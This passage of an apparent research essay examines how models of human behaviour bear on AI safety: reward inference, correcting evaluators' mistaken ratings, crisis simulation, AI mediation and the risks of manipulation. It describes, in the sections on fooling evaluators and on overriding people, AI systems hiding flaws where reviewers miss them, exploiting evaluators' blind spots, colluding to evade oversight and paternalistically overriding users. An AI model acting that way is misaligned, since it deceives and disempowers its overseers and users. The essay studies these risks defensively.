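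Their encouraging result requires a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, raising the value of an option must never make a person less likely to choose it. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/*c* times the human model's average error, where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the human model's average error therefore halves this limit.

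The researchers tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, in which the system had to infer the landing pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so the system inferred the wrong position when its model assumed near-perfect piloting. As the researchers shifted the model towards the players' real behaviour, the estimates improved steadily, and small errors in the model never caused huge errors in the inferred reward. This supports work on better human models, although the game had only one unknown number to infer, far fewer than human values have.

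The discouraging case is also more likely when a system is trained to win approval. Training on ratings favours answers that reviewers overrate, so the reviewers' errors collect in the data the system learns from. The landing game, by contrast, involved no search for moves that its players would misjudge.

Some researchers hope to limit the damage by keeping the system uncertain about what people want. Dragan recommends this for accidental patterns, as when a few emojis earn good ratings and the system concludes that more would be better, but she says it does not handle systematic bias. In the bedtime example, each night of data would make the system more confident in the wrong answer.

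Dragan also thinks that lack of knowledge about people is no longer the main problem. Around 2015, she worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards. By 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini could tell that the owner probably cared about the house of cards. But developers don't know how to turn such knowledge into a training target, and a chatbot's stated views can depend on how a question is worded. When Dragan asked a chatbot whether it would make people merely believe they were happy, it answered no if it had to explain its answer and yes otherwise.

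This narrows the case for research. If general AI systems already know a lot about people, another broad predictor of human behaviour may add little to safety. Developers have a greater need for models they can inspect and apply to the ratings they collect.

### Correcting ratings for what evaluators believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a human model of this kind for cases where evaluators' ratings rest on a false belief about what the system did. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Standard training treats their approval as a reward for what the hand actually did. If developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could treat the approval as a reward for grasping instead.

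Lang and Forré describe each behaviour by the strength of its features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. The evaluator attaches a value *R* to each feature. The behaviour's true value is the sum of these values, each weighted by the feature's actual strength. The evaluator's rating instead uses the strengths they believe the features have. Developers who know what the evaluator believes can work backwards from the ratings to *R*, then use *R* to score the actual behaviour.

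One of their examples involves a reviewer who misses a security hole. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she gives a working program 2 points and takes off 5 if she sees a hole. She gives a sound program 2 points, a program with an obvious hole −3, and a program with a hidden hole 2. A system that compares her ratings with the programs' actual contents would average the ratings of the two programs with holes and conclude that the penalty for a hole is only 2.5 points. If she missed nine out of every ten holes, the apparent penalty would drop to half a point. A system that knew what she had noticed would treat the third rating as a rating for a sound program and recover the full 5-point penalty.

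The correction works only if evaluators notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes. If the reviewer had never spotted a hole, her ratings would not show how much she minded holes, and a reward for creating them would fit the data just as well. Lang and Forré call this uncertainty "ambiguity". They prove that it disappears when the beliefs behind the ratings are varied enough to cover the feature combinations that can occur. In another example, a child's ratings of four stories are enough to work out how much she likes rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Three ratings are enough if the developers already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

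In practice, nobody has a complete list of the features an evaluator cares about, let alone of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a very capable language model to represent the features. To represent the beliefs, they would prompt the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. A prompt might change what the model writes without changing what it represents internally, in which case developers would correct the ratings for beliefs that the evaluators never held.

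### Measuring evaluators' errors

Experiments can measure some errors directly. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that AI training depends on uncertainties about human rationality, emotion and bias that only experiments on people can resolve. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* includes the question of whether training should give less weight to ratings from people who are unsure or who misjudge their own reliability.

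One measurable error is deference to the AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its first answers were correct on three questions out of four. After talking to it, participants were right 71 per cent of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. The probability they gave to its answer rose from 53 to 81 per cent, and it rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less.

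A developer who knows how strong this pull is can treat agreement as weaker evidence. Recchia and colleagues also tried to reduce the pull by showing some participants the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. These participants did better on questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

Developers can also predict when the AI is likely to be wrong, and ask people only then. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) with 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini. An AI checker searched for evidence and judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. The checker was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 80.6 per cent for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent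 or lower, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the checker 60.5 per cent. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

Giving the raters the checker's search results and quotations raised the figure further, to 91.3 per cent. When raters also saw the checker's verdicts and confidence, they relied on it too heavily. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little, though a range of other thresholds also beat the checker alone. Once raters had improved with practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping them.

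A broader test in October 2026 was less successful. Shi, Christ and colleagues (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, covering subjects such as deception, unsafe actions and bias. Groups of three people were right on 62.5 per cent of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3 per cent, but they often failed on different items. Someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0 per cent of the time. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human–AI pairings. Even when they used the best rule for choosing between human and AI answers in each combination, picked after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

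People who had help from the AI were also worse at catching its errors. On items that Sonnet got wrong, groups that saw three suggested answers with reasons were right 20.6 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for unaided groups. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not prove that the suggestions caused the difference.

Differences between the two studies may explain their results. Jain and colleagues studied one task and had a confidence score that tracked accuracy fairly well. Shi and colleagues applied each rule across several very different tasks, and Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one only 73 per cent of the time. Developers can apparently predict errors on a task they have studied closely, but they cannot yet count on doing so on other tasks.

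### A guide to fooling evaluators

A model that predicts which security holes reviewers will notice also predicts which ones they will miss. An AI system with access to that model could put security holes where reviewers wouldn't find them, which is the danger the audit argument describes.

Supporters of this research can reply that systems find people's weaknesses anyway. The models that Williams and Carroll trained learned to pick out vulnerable users without any description of human error. If developers refused to study evaluators' mistakes, they would know less about them, but systems could still learn to exploit them. This argument holds for mistakes that a system can discover by trial and error over thousands of ratings. It is weaker for rare decisions, such as whether to release a new system, where a deceptive system might get only one attempt and a good description of evaluators'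 mistakes could help it succeed.

Developers could also keep the error model away from the system they are training. Secrecy can protect details such as the blind spots of a particular group of raters, but not general facts about human bias, which appear throughout language models' training text. Lang and Forré's proposal makes separation especially difficult because it builds the model of evaluators' beliefs by adapting a capable AI model. If that is the system in training, it already contains the knowledge that developers want to withhold. Even an entirely separate error model leaks some information if its corrections change the system's rewards.

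Developers could disclose less information by using the error model only to decide when to distrust a rating. In the three-program example, they would discard the rating for the program with the hidden hole. The other two ratings would still show the full 5-point penalty, and the system would receive no reward based on the reviewer's mistake.

In the transport example from the previous section, reviewers passed 18 good designs and 48 bad ones from a system that had learned to win their approval, so only 27 per cent of the passed designs were good. Suppose an error model flags half of those bad designs and, by mistake, a tenth of the good ones. About 16 good designs and 24 bad ones remain, and the good share rises to 40 per cent. The gain is real, but the share is still far below the 69 per cent for a system that had no information about its reviewers.

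The gain also depends on the system not learning to avoid the flags. If the error model flagged only a tenth of the bad designs, the same rate as for good ones, the share would fall back to 27 per cent. Developers can reduce this risk by leaving the flags out of training and using them only in a final check. The system would then adapt to the flags only when engineers revised it after a failed check. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this weaker pressure in their own plan.

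Distrusting a rating also helps little unless there is a better judge to turn to. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet and the human group were both wrong on the same 22 per cent of items, so no rule for choosing between them could have helped on those items. Discarding every rating that involves a particular flaw would bring back Lang and Forré's ambiguity, since no information about that flaw would remain. Because raters change with practice, as Jain and colleagues found, developers would also have to keep measuring the raters' errors. The replies are therefore strongest for an error model that developers build separately, update often and use only in final checks on familiar tasks.

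### Overriding people for their own good

A system might use an accurate human model without deceiving anyone and still take too much control. If it knew that the woman wanted sleep but usually didn't choose it, it could lock her television at eleven and, by its own measure, leave her better off.

Armstrong and Mindermann show in a simple mathematical model that a system designed to maximise a person's inferred reward scores higher by overriding them whenever they are less than fully rational. It may even score higher by giving people new wants that are easy to satisfy, if it assigns a small probability to those being what they really want. They point out that their model does not yet include ideas such as self-determination.

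Developers would have to add that value as another normative assumption. They might let the system remind the woman at eleven of what she decided that morning, but not let it lock the television. The system could not learn from her behaviour alone that she would accept the reminder and resent the lock, because any record of her choices is also consistent with her wanting the opposite.

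## The case for simulating people to prevent catastrophes

Human models could also reduce existential risk outside AI training, by helping people manage crises, reach agreements and check AI systems before release. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues for speeding up AI applications for these purposes. One example is software that searches a large range of possible agreements and examines what different coalitions would think of each, which requires a human model. The paper accepts that the market would produce many of these applications anyway, in some cases only weeks or months later. But it argues that when AI is advancing quickly, even a short lead could put a protective tool in place before the danger it addresses arises.

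### Forecasting reactions to a crisis

Suppose a deadly new virus appears and a government has to choose between three quarantine rules. Epidemiologists can estimate how well each rule would work if everyone obeyed it, but not how many people would obey. Officials could try the rules on a simulated population, find out which groups would refuse, and change the rules before announcing them.

For a simulation to reduce existential risk, its forecast has to be accurate in a situation nobody has lived through, and officials have to act on it. Their better decision must also change the course of an outbreak that might otherwise cause a permanent collapse.

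In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Joon Sung Park, who founded Simile, suggests simulating bank runs, countries' failure to cooperate on climate change, and the early signs that a democracy is about to collapse. He imagines simulations that cost $100 million and run for months. His best-known experiment was far smaller, with 25 simulated characters in a game town called Smallville. One character organised a Valentine's Day party, which some guests forgot to attend.

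Some of Simile's clients already ask it to simulate their earnings calls, where executives present results to investors. The success of a crisis announcement also depends on how its audience reacts. But companies hold earnings calls every few months and can compare the simulation with what happened, while a government facing a new kind of emergency has no similar record to check a simulation against.

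Park distinguishes between simulations that converge and simulations that diverge. A simulated social network always develops a few highly connected members, even if the simulation gets individuals slightly wrong. An election, or the events that led to the First World War, might turn out differently on each run, so he would run the simulation perhaps 100 times and count how often each result occurs. The count shows how much the results vary, but not whether they are right. If the simulated voters all share the same bias, 95 matching results out of 100 could still be wrong. Park also suggests using such simulations to find possible outcomes and prepare for them. This more modest use suits catastrophes better, because an emergency planner can benefit from a scenario nobody had thought of without knowing how likely it is.

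Leaders are harder to simulate than publics, because there are few of them and they rarely face comparable crises. Language models playing leaders have so far been warlike. Rivera and colleagues had five models respond to a simulated 14-day crisis by choosing from 27 options, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of the simulation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), placed three newer models in nuclear crises spanning more than 300 turns, and that all three readily crossed nuclear thresholds. It also cites Lamparth and colleagues, who gave a US–China crisis to language models and to national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive.

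These experiments mainly concern how AI would behave if governments relied on its advice. They also suggest that an unmodified language model is a poor model of a human leader, and overestimating the chance of an attack could be disastrous. Suppose a president would strike first if the chance of an enemy attack were above 20 per cent. If the true chance is 5 per cent but the simulation puts it at 30, the president would start a war because of a forecast that was meant to prevent one.

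Researchers can check for this bias by comparing simulations with the historical record. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares its models' actions with those of real governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. A simulator that escalated more often than those governments did would need correcting before any government used it.

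### Agreements between rivals

Two companies might both prefer to slow down and test their AI systems properly, yet each keeps racing because it expects the other to. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that automated negotiation could help companies and countries find alternatives to racing that both sides want. A human model would predict which of many possible deals both would accept. The rivals would still have to check that each was keeping its word and use the time they gained for safety.

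The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). A second model predicts from each member's written opinion how that member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the winner. Members then write criticisms of it, and the system produces a revised statement in the same way.

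The system can use the predicted rankings to find a compromise. In a simplified example, five people are considering drafts A, B and C. Two rank them A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Only one person puts C first, but three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to B, so C wins. When the researchers tested the parts of the system separately, they found that this simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

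Participants had a modest preference for the AI's statements over those of human mediators, choosing them just over 56 per cent of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided after the discussion than before it. The paper reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely together. Approval can differ from benefit here too, because a system that predicts which wording people will accept might find wording that hides their disagreements.

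People may also not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was facilitating it, especially if they were sceptical of AI.

Discussions about the voting age are very different from negotiations between enemies. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes a trial during a war. From April to July 2024, the researchers worked with civil society peacebuilders from three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held a separate dialogue about its values and what it would not accept from the others. About 120 people then joined a shared dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

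Nobody could vote on every statement that other people had written, so software predicted the missing votes from the votes cast. One of the two methods for choosing statements scored each one by its level of agreement in the group that agreed least, so a statement with 96, 90 and 40 per cent agreement in the three groups would score 40. A language model condensed the most widely accepted statements, people from all sides reviewed the results, and everyone voted on the final versions. The final vote used no predictions, so an error in the human model could waste the participants' time but could not create a false agreement.

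The participants agreed on five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 per cent support in every group. They ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. Five messages to people in the region had at least 84 per cent support in every group. Konya and colleagues point out that the participants were self-selected peacebuilders, and that vague statements attract agreement more easily than specific ones. The trial shows that such a process can work during a violent conflict when the participants already want peace, but without a comparison group it can't show how much the software contributed.

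Negotiators with something to lose also disagree because they hide information. A buyer who reveals an urgent deadline invites the seller to raise the price. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a way around this problem with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, after a pair had agreed on a deal, a language model interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a better one. The first deal stood unless both sides accepted the replacement. Because the price was already settled, the buyer could safely mention the deadline, and the seller could admit to wanting a quick sale too.

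In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, pairs adopted the AI's proposal 87 per cent of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. People who had the AI's help rated their satisfaction with the final deal 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. Older software had done much worse. In one study, only 21 of 163 pairs with inefficient deals improved them. However, the comparison group in Yang and Nyarko's experiment had no second stage, so some of the benefit may have come from having another chance to think.

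The method suits a single sale better than a lasting rivalry. Once the domain is sold, the seller gains nothing from knowing the buyer's deadline. But a country that admits it cannot afford another year of an arms race reveals something its rival can use in the next dispute, so it would have to trust the intermediary completely. The method also starts from an existing deal, and companies racing to build advanced AI may not have one.

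An AI mediator might help earlier, while people are still arguing. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, asked 164 people to play an online seller arguing with an angry customer over a basketball jersey. AI mediators reduced negative emotion more, and suggested more trade-offs, than human mediators did. The evidence that they helped people find better deals was only marginally significant. The human mediators were novices recruited online, and a language model always played the customer, so the result is weak evidence of how AI mediators would compare with professional diplomats.

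### Testing AI systems for harm to judgement

In *Cognitive Security as an AI Safety Cause Area* (May 2026), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt proposed a programme to protect what he calls cognitive security, people's ability to maintain control over their beliefs and actions. His examples of failure include delusions that developed during long conversations with chatbots, and a fraud in which criminals obtained $25.6 million by imitating executives of the engineering company Arup on a video call.

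Steinhardt wants independent evaluators to test AI systems for these effects. They would run frequent, large-scale tests on realistic simulated people, and study real people to check the simulations and measure long-term harm. He also wants companies to disclose what they reward in training, and the law to be clearer about liability for harm. He expects support from child-safety campaigners, who already have political influence in the United States.

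Steinhardt connects these harms to existential risk by arguing that if AI can exploit adults, it can also exploit children, and that protecting either group requires much the same institutions. A regulator that learns to test chatbots for their effects on teenagers would already have staff, methods and legal powers when it needed to test whether a system could manipulate its developers. This argument is plausible but uncertain, because a test designed for vulnerable teenagers might miss a strategy aimed at an expert.

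Simulations have an ethical advantage over experiments on people, because few people would agree to a conversation that might make them delusional and no responsible researcher would ask them to. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of nine chatbots with 30 simulated users, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action. A language model played each user in three conversations with each chatbot, of up to ten exchanges each. Another language model scored the resulting 810 conversations for signs of harm.

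The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, and it was worst with simulated users prone to psychosis or mania. Simulated users without a mental-health problem provoked less of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Replacing the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one improved the chatbot's later replies, and a difference was still detectable five exchanges later. A developer could therefore train a filter before release to catch the first bad reply.

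*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) ran such tests on four language models over 157,054 turns of conversation, using scenarios based on real cases of harm. But both projects examine what chatbots say to a simulated person, so neither can measure whether a real person's judgement gets worse over a year. To measure that, Steinhardt's programme would need studies like the one by Allcott and colleagues, who paid a random group of Facebook users to stop using the site and measured how their well-being changed.

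### A simulator that could also serve manipulators

One reader of Steinhardt's post objected that a good simulator of how AI affects people could also be used to work out how to influence them with AI. A company could run the same test but keep whichever replies changed the simulated person's mind most.

The reply in the discussion was that the simulated people only have to be realistic enough to make the chatbot behave as it would with real users. They also only have to model short-term reactions, which a large company can already measure in its own users, so an unscrupulous company would gain little. Outside evaluators would gain much more, because simulations let them compare chatbots under the same conditions without needing users of their own.

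The first part of this reply is strongest for tests like the one by Weilnhammer and colleagues. Their simulated users had to sound like people in distress but did not have to change their beliefs as real people would. Reversing the test would produce replies that the scoring model rated harmful, but those replies might not manipulate a real person. A simulator that accurately predicted changes in belief would be a better test of cognitive security, but also a more useful tool for manipulation.

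The point about existing users is much weaker for anyone who has none. A foreign intelligence service, a new political group or a gang of fraudsters has the same problem as the outside evaluator, and a simulator would solve it for them too. The problem seems common even in business. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Park says clients often struggle to reach the people they want to study and usually test five to ten ideas at most. He offers them the prospect of testing 1,000 ideas on 1,000 different groups.

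By a rough calculation, an accurate simulator could spare a campaign from testing its messages on millions of people. To reliably detect that a message persuades 52 per cent of people rather than the usual 50 per cent, a campaign would need to show it to about 10,000 people and have a comparison group of the same size. Testing 1,000 messages would take about ten million people. A platform with a billion users could manage that, but a small group could not.

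The group could test its messages by buying advertisements aimed at someone else's users. Park's interviewer asks why companies don't do this, and for an ordinary product it may well be good enough. But advertisements cost money, leave records and alert opponents, whereas a simulation can run in private. Advertisements are also a poor way to practise on a few important people, such as the staff who decide whether to release an AI system.

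Large companies would also benefit in these cases. When OpenAI released an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in 2025, the problem became public because real users saw its replies. A company that tested manipulative replies on simulated users could discard the ones people would notice and release only the rest. The reply in the discussion therefore supports giving outside evaluators simulators that provoke bad behaviour from chatbots, but not publishing accurate simulators of how people change their minds.

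### Forecasts that change behaviour

Another objection is that any forecast can change the behaviour of the people it describes if they read it. If a central bank publishes a prediction that many people will withdraw their savings, more people may rush to withdraw theirs. The simulation would not have accounted for this, because it modelled people who had not heard the forecast.

Let *x* be the share of savers who will withdraw their money according to the forecast, and *f*(*x*) the share who do so after reading it. The forecast comes true only if *f*(*x*) = *x*. Suppose that 5 per cent would withdraw anyway, and that each percentage point in the forecast adds half a point:

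*f*(*x*) = 0.05 + 0.5*x*

If a forecaster ignores the effect of publication and announces that 5 per cent will withdraw, 7.5 per cent do. A forecast of 10 per cent, which allows for that effect, is exactly right, but publishing it doubles withdrawals from the 5 per cent that would have occurred without a forecast.

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true. If savers panic only when the forecast chance of a bank run is above 30 per cent, a forecast of 5 per cent might produce a calm week and a forecast of 90 per cent might cause a run. Whoever publishes the forecast then decides what happens. In other cases no forecast would come true. For example, people might ignore a quarantine if they heard that most others would obey it, and obey it if they heard that most others would not.

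Forecasters can reply that they could include publication in the simulation and see how the simulated people react to it. This helps if the simulation accurately predicts reactions to forecasts as well as to events. They can also say that accuracy isn't always the goal, since a forecast of war that frightens two governments into negotiating has succeeded even though no war follows. But nobody could then tell whether the forecast had been right, which is a problem for Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's hope that people will come to trust forecasting systems because of their strong record.

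Officials can avoid the problem with the public's reaction by keeping the forecast secret and using it to change the policy. Rival governments would be harder to deal with, because they might guess that someone was simulating them and behave unpredictably or plant misleading information.

### Forecasts that help rulers stay in power

Secret forecasts would also give a government an advantage over its own people, which could help make a dictatorship permanent. Bales (2025) notes in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that states can already use AI to infer private facts about people, enforce repressive laws and identify protesters. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power.

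A model of a whole population could add to these dangers without identifying anyone. Suppose a president wants to cancel an election but fears a 20 per cent chance of an uprising. Advisers could try hundreds of versions of the plan on a simulated public, varying the excuse, the date and the payments to particular regions, until they found one with a 2 per cent chance. Fear of the public restrains rulers partly because they can't predict how it will react, and an accurate simulation would weaken that restraint. A company could use the same method to learn how far it could go before its users or workers organised against it.

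Defenders of the research can point out that rulers already have polls, informers and secret police. People in a dictatorship may also be hard to simulate, because the simulation would be trained on what they say, and people who fear punishment don't say what they think. That protection is weaker in a democracy that is turning into a dictatorship, because the simulation could be trained on years of honest surveys.

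A better reply is that opposition parties, courts and journalists could use simulations too. Park's idea of detecting the early signs of a collapsing democracy would be most useful to them. Equal access would not give them equal power, because a government can act on a forecast with police, money and broadcasters. But ordinary people, unlike a ruler, could use a forecast to decide whether to join a protest. Many will go only if they expect others to come, so a credible public forecast that most of the country opposes the president could bring out people who would otherwise stay at home.

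Publishing forecasts makes them less reliable but also harder for a ruler to exploit. A government could publish its forecasts about elections and protests but keep those about bank runs confidential for a limited time, while letting a court or an opposition committee read them. This arrangement would depend on the government obeying the rules, which it would be least likely to do when trying to stay in power.

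## The case for advancing protective uses first

The same simulated public could help a president cancel an election or help the opposition stop it. Those who want to advance protective uses first therefore think the net effect of human modelling on existential risk depends on which parts researchers build, in what order, and who may use the results. For example, they might fund a test for manipulative chatbots straight away but withhold an accurate model of how people change their minds from the public until defences exist.

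### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom named this approach "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper, which Nielsen quotes and criticises in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Bostrom thought that probably nobody could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. For some technologies, such as tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But societies can influence how fast technologies arrive, and sometimes in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

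*Differential technology development*, a working paper by Sandbrink, Hobbs and others, restates the principle in terms of relative timing. Suppose a reliable detector of manipulation would arrive two years after the first highly manipulative chatbots. Researchers could close this gap by finishing the detector two years sooner, or developers could by releasing the chatbots two years later. A project that sped up both by two years would leave the gap the same length and make it start sooner.

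In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes three ways one technology can make another safer. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as coded locks did for nuclear weapons from the 1960s. A defensive technology limits the damage without modifying the dangerous technology, and a substitute does the same job with less risk. For human models, a safety technology might be a simulator that blocks certain requests, and a defensive technology might be a test that exposes manipulative chatbots. A narrow model of reviewers' errors could be a substitute for a general model of human psychology. Sandberg adds that the military resented the nuclear locks, took years to adopt them fully and may have set the codes to zeros, so safety features added late may achieve little.

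Sandberg also reviews past attempts to ban technologies and finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority decides. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and failed because the code was too easy to copy. Human models resemble encryption in that a population simulator can run on a laptop and many companies want one.

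Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. A ban, like a lock, can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people. Opponents of nuclear power never got a general ban, but they probably stopped or delayed some types of nuclear technology by making them more expensive to develop. Likewise, a ban on selling simulations to political campaigns would not stop a secret service, but it might reduce the number of people working on the method.

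Protective projects have another advantage over bans, because a ban needs everyone to comply. Sandberg calls this difficulty the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose 20 groups could each publish a dangerous method, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 64 per cent. A protective project needs only one supporter, so if each of 20 funders has a 10 per cent chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent.

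Sandberg expects the approach to work best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem and people can agree on whether it worked. He expects it to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. This favours narrow tools. For example, an evaluator can count how often a chatbot lies to simulated teenagers before and after a fix. Simile says in *The Simulation Company* that it is developing a model that predicts human behaviour "in any situation, at any scale", and nobody could make a similar count for that model.

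### Skills that help both cooperation and coercion

Researchers in cooperative AI, a field that aims to help people and machines work together, face the same problem. Dafoe and colleagues (2020) argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that many of the skills needed for cooperation also help with coercion, which they define as using threats or force to get something from someone. A negotiator who knows that a company will run out of money in March can offer to pay early, or can stall until February and demand a lower price. The ability to make believable promises also makes threats believable, and an agent that learns to convince others of its honesty can use the same skill to deceive them.

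*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) applies this point to theory of mind, which helps AI systems cooperate with people but is also necessary for manipulation and deception. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that AI agents might use it to exploit one another or to collude. Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders, so a system that cooperates very well could be dangerous if it helped other AI systems evade human oversight.

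Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless suggest that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill are usually good on balance. When two chess players both take lessons, neither gains much of an advantage. Similarly, equal gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up.

The argument that gains on both sides cancel out is weaker for human models because the gains are unlikely to be equal. A company can buy a simulation of its customers, but few of them can simulate the company. People also can't improve their own judgement as fast as engineers can improve a simulator. The gains might cancel out if everyone had an AI assistant that recognised manipulation, which is a reason to build such assistants first.

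Dafoe and colleagues ask which skills favour cooperation over coercion. One candidate is communication that listeners can freely ignore, because they will stop paying attention if it doesn't help them. Others are trusted mediators, reputation systems, and contracts that bind several parties. The mediator that Yang and Nyarko tested is a good example, because its proposal replaced the existing deal only if both sides accepted. A simulator that one side secretly uses to find the other's weak points does not favour cooperation in this way, because the other side cannot refuse. But being free to ignore a message protects people only if they can tell when listening is bad for them, and a skilled manipulator would keep them from noticing.

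The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, has adopted a similar aim. It supports work that advances skills likely to increase welfare in many settings more than skills that also help with deception, manipulation or taking power away from others. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* invites proposals on whether, and how far, such selective development is possible. In 2025 the foundation began funding a project at Uppsala University to measure AI systems' coercive abilities, some of which are also essential for cooperation.

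If researchers can't separate the skills, they might still influence how a system uses them. The foundation distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) tested the difference in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, using ten invented local disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter. They asked seven language models to help one side argue its case. In one version of the request, the model had to be open about another group's main concern. In another, the user wanted the sharpest framing, short caveats and less space for the opposition.

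The sharper request raised the models' average score for helping with manipulation by 1.17 points on a five-point scale and lowered their score for preserving dissenting views by 1.67 points. When the user asked openly for a false impression of consensus, Claude Haiku always refused or steered the user towards a legitimate alternative, but its manipulation score rose from 1.0 to 2.6 under the subtler request. A short instruction to identify everyone affected and keep their concerns in view lowered GPT-5.4's score from 2.1 to 1.3. The exact figures deserve little weight because a Claude model did the scoring and there were only ten disputes. But the results suggest that developers can make an assistant less willing to manipulate without making it less able to understand people.

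This remedy does little for a simulator. A chatbot that writes a misleading speech takes part in the manipulation, whereas a simulator might only predict that one speech will win 3 per cent more support than another, and its user decides what to do with that prediction. The simulator's makers therefore have to control what it can predict and who may use it.

### A test of the net effect

A simple calculation can show whether a proposed project would reduce existential risk. It uses six quantities:

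| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *b* | The fall in existential risk if people adopt the protective use |
| *q* | The chance that they adopt it |
| *d* | The share of that benefit that would not have arisen without the research |
| *h* | The rise in existential risk from misuse if there are no safeguards |
| *s* | The share of that harm that safeguards remove |
| *c* | The share of that harm that would not have arisen without the research |

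The research lowers risk if:

*d* × *q* × *b* > *c* × (1 − *s*) × *h*

Suppose a project to model how people misjudge AI systems could reduce existential risk by 0.5 percentage points if developers adopted it, and the chance of adoption is 0.4. Without the project, 80 per cent of the benefit would never arise, so *d* is 0.8. The expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.16 percentage points.

Suppose misuse of the same knowledge could add 1 percentage point of risk, and safeguards would remove 30 per cent of that. If other people would have discovered nearly all of it anyway, *c* might be 0.1. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.07 points, and the project lowers risk by 0.09 points overall. If *c* is 0.5, the expected harm is 0.35 points and the project raises risk by 0.19 points overall. The expected benefit and harm are equal when *c* is about 0.23.

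A funder who considers those two values of *c* equally likely should expect the project to raise risk by 0.05 points, because the possible increase is larger than the possible reduction. Better safeguards could make the project worthwhile, but with *c* at 0.5 they would have to remove at least 68 per cent of the harm instead of 30.

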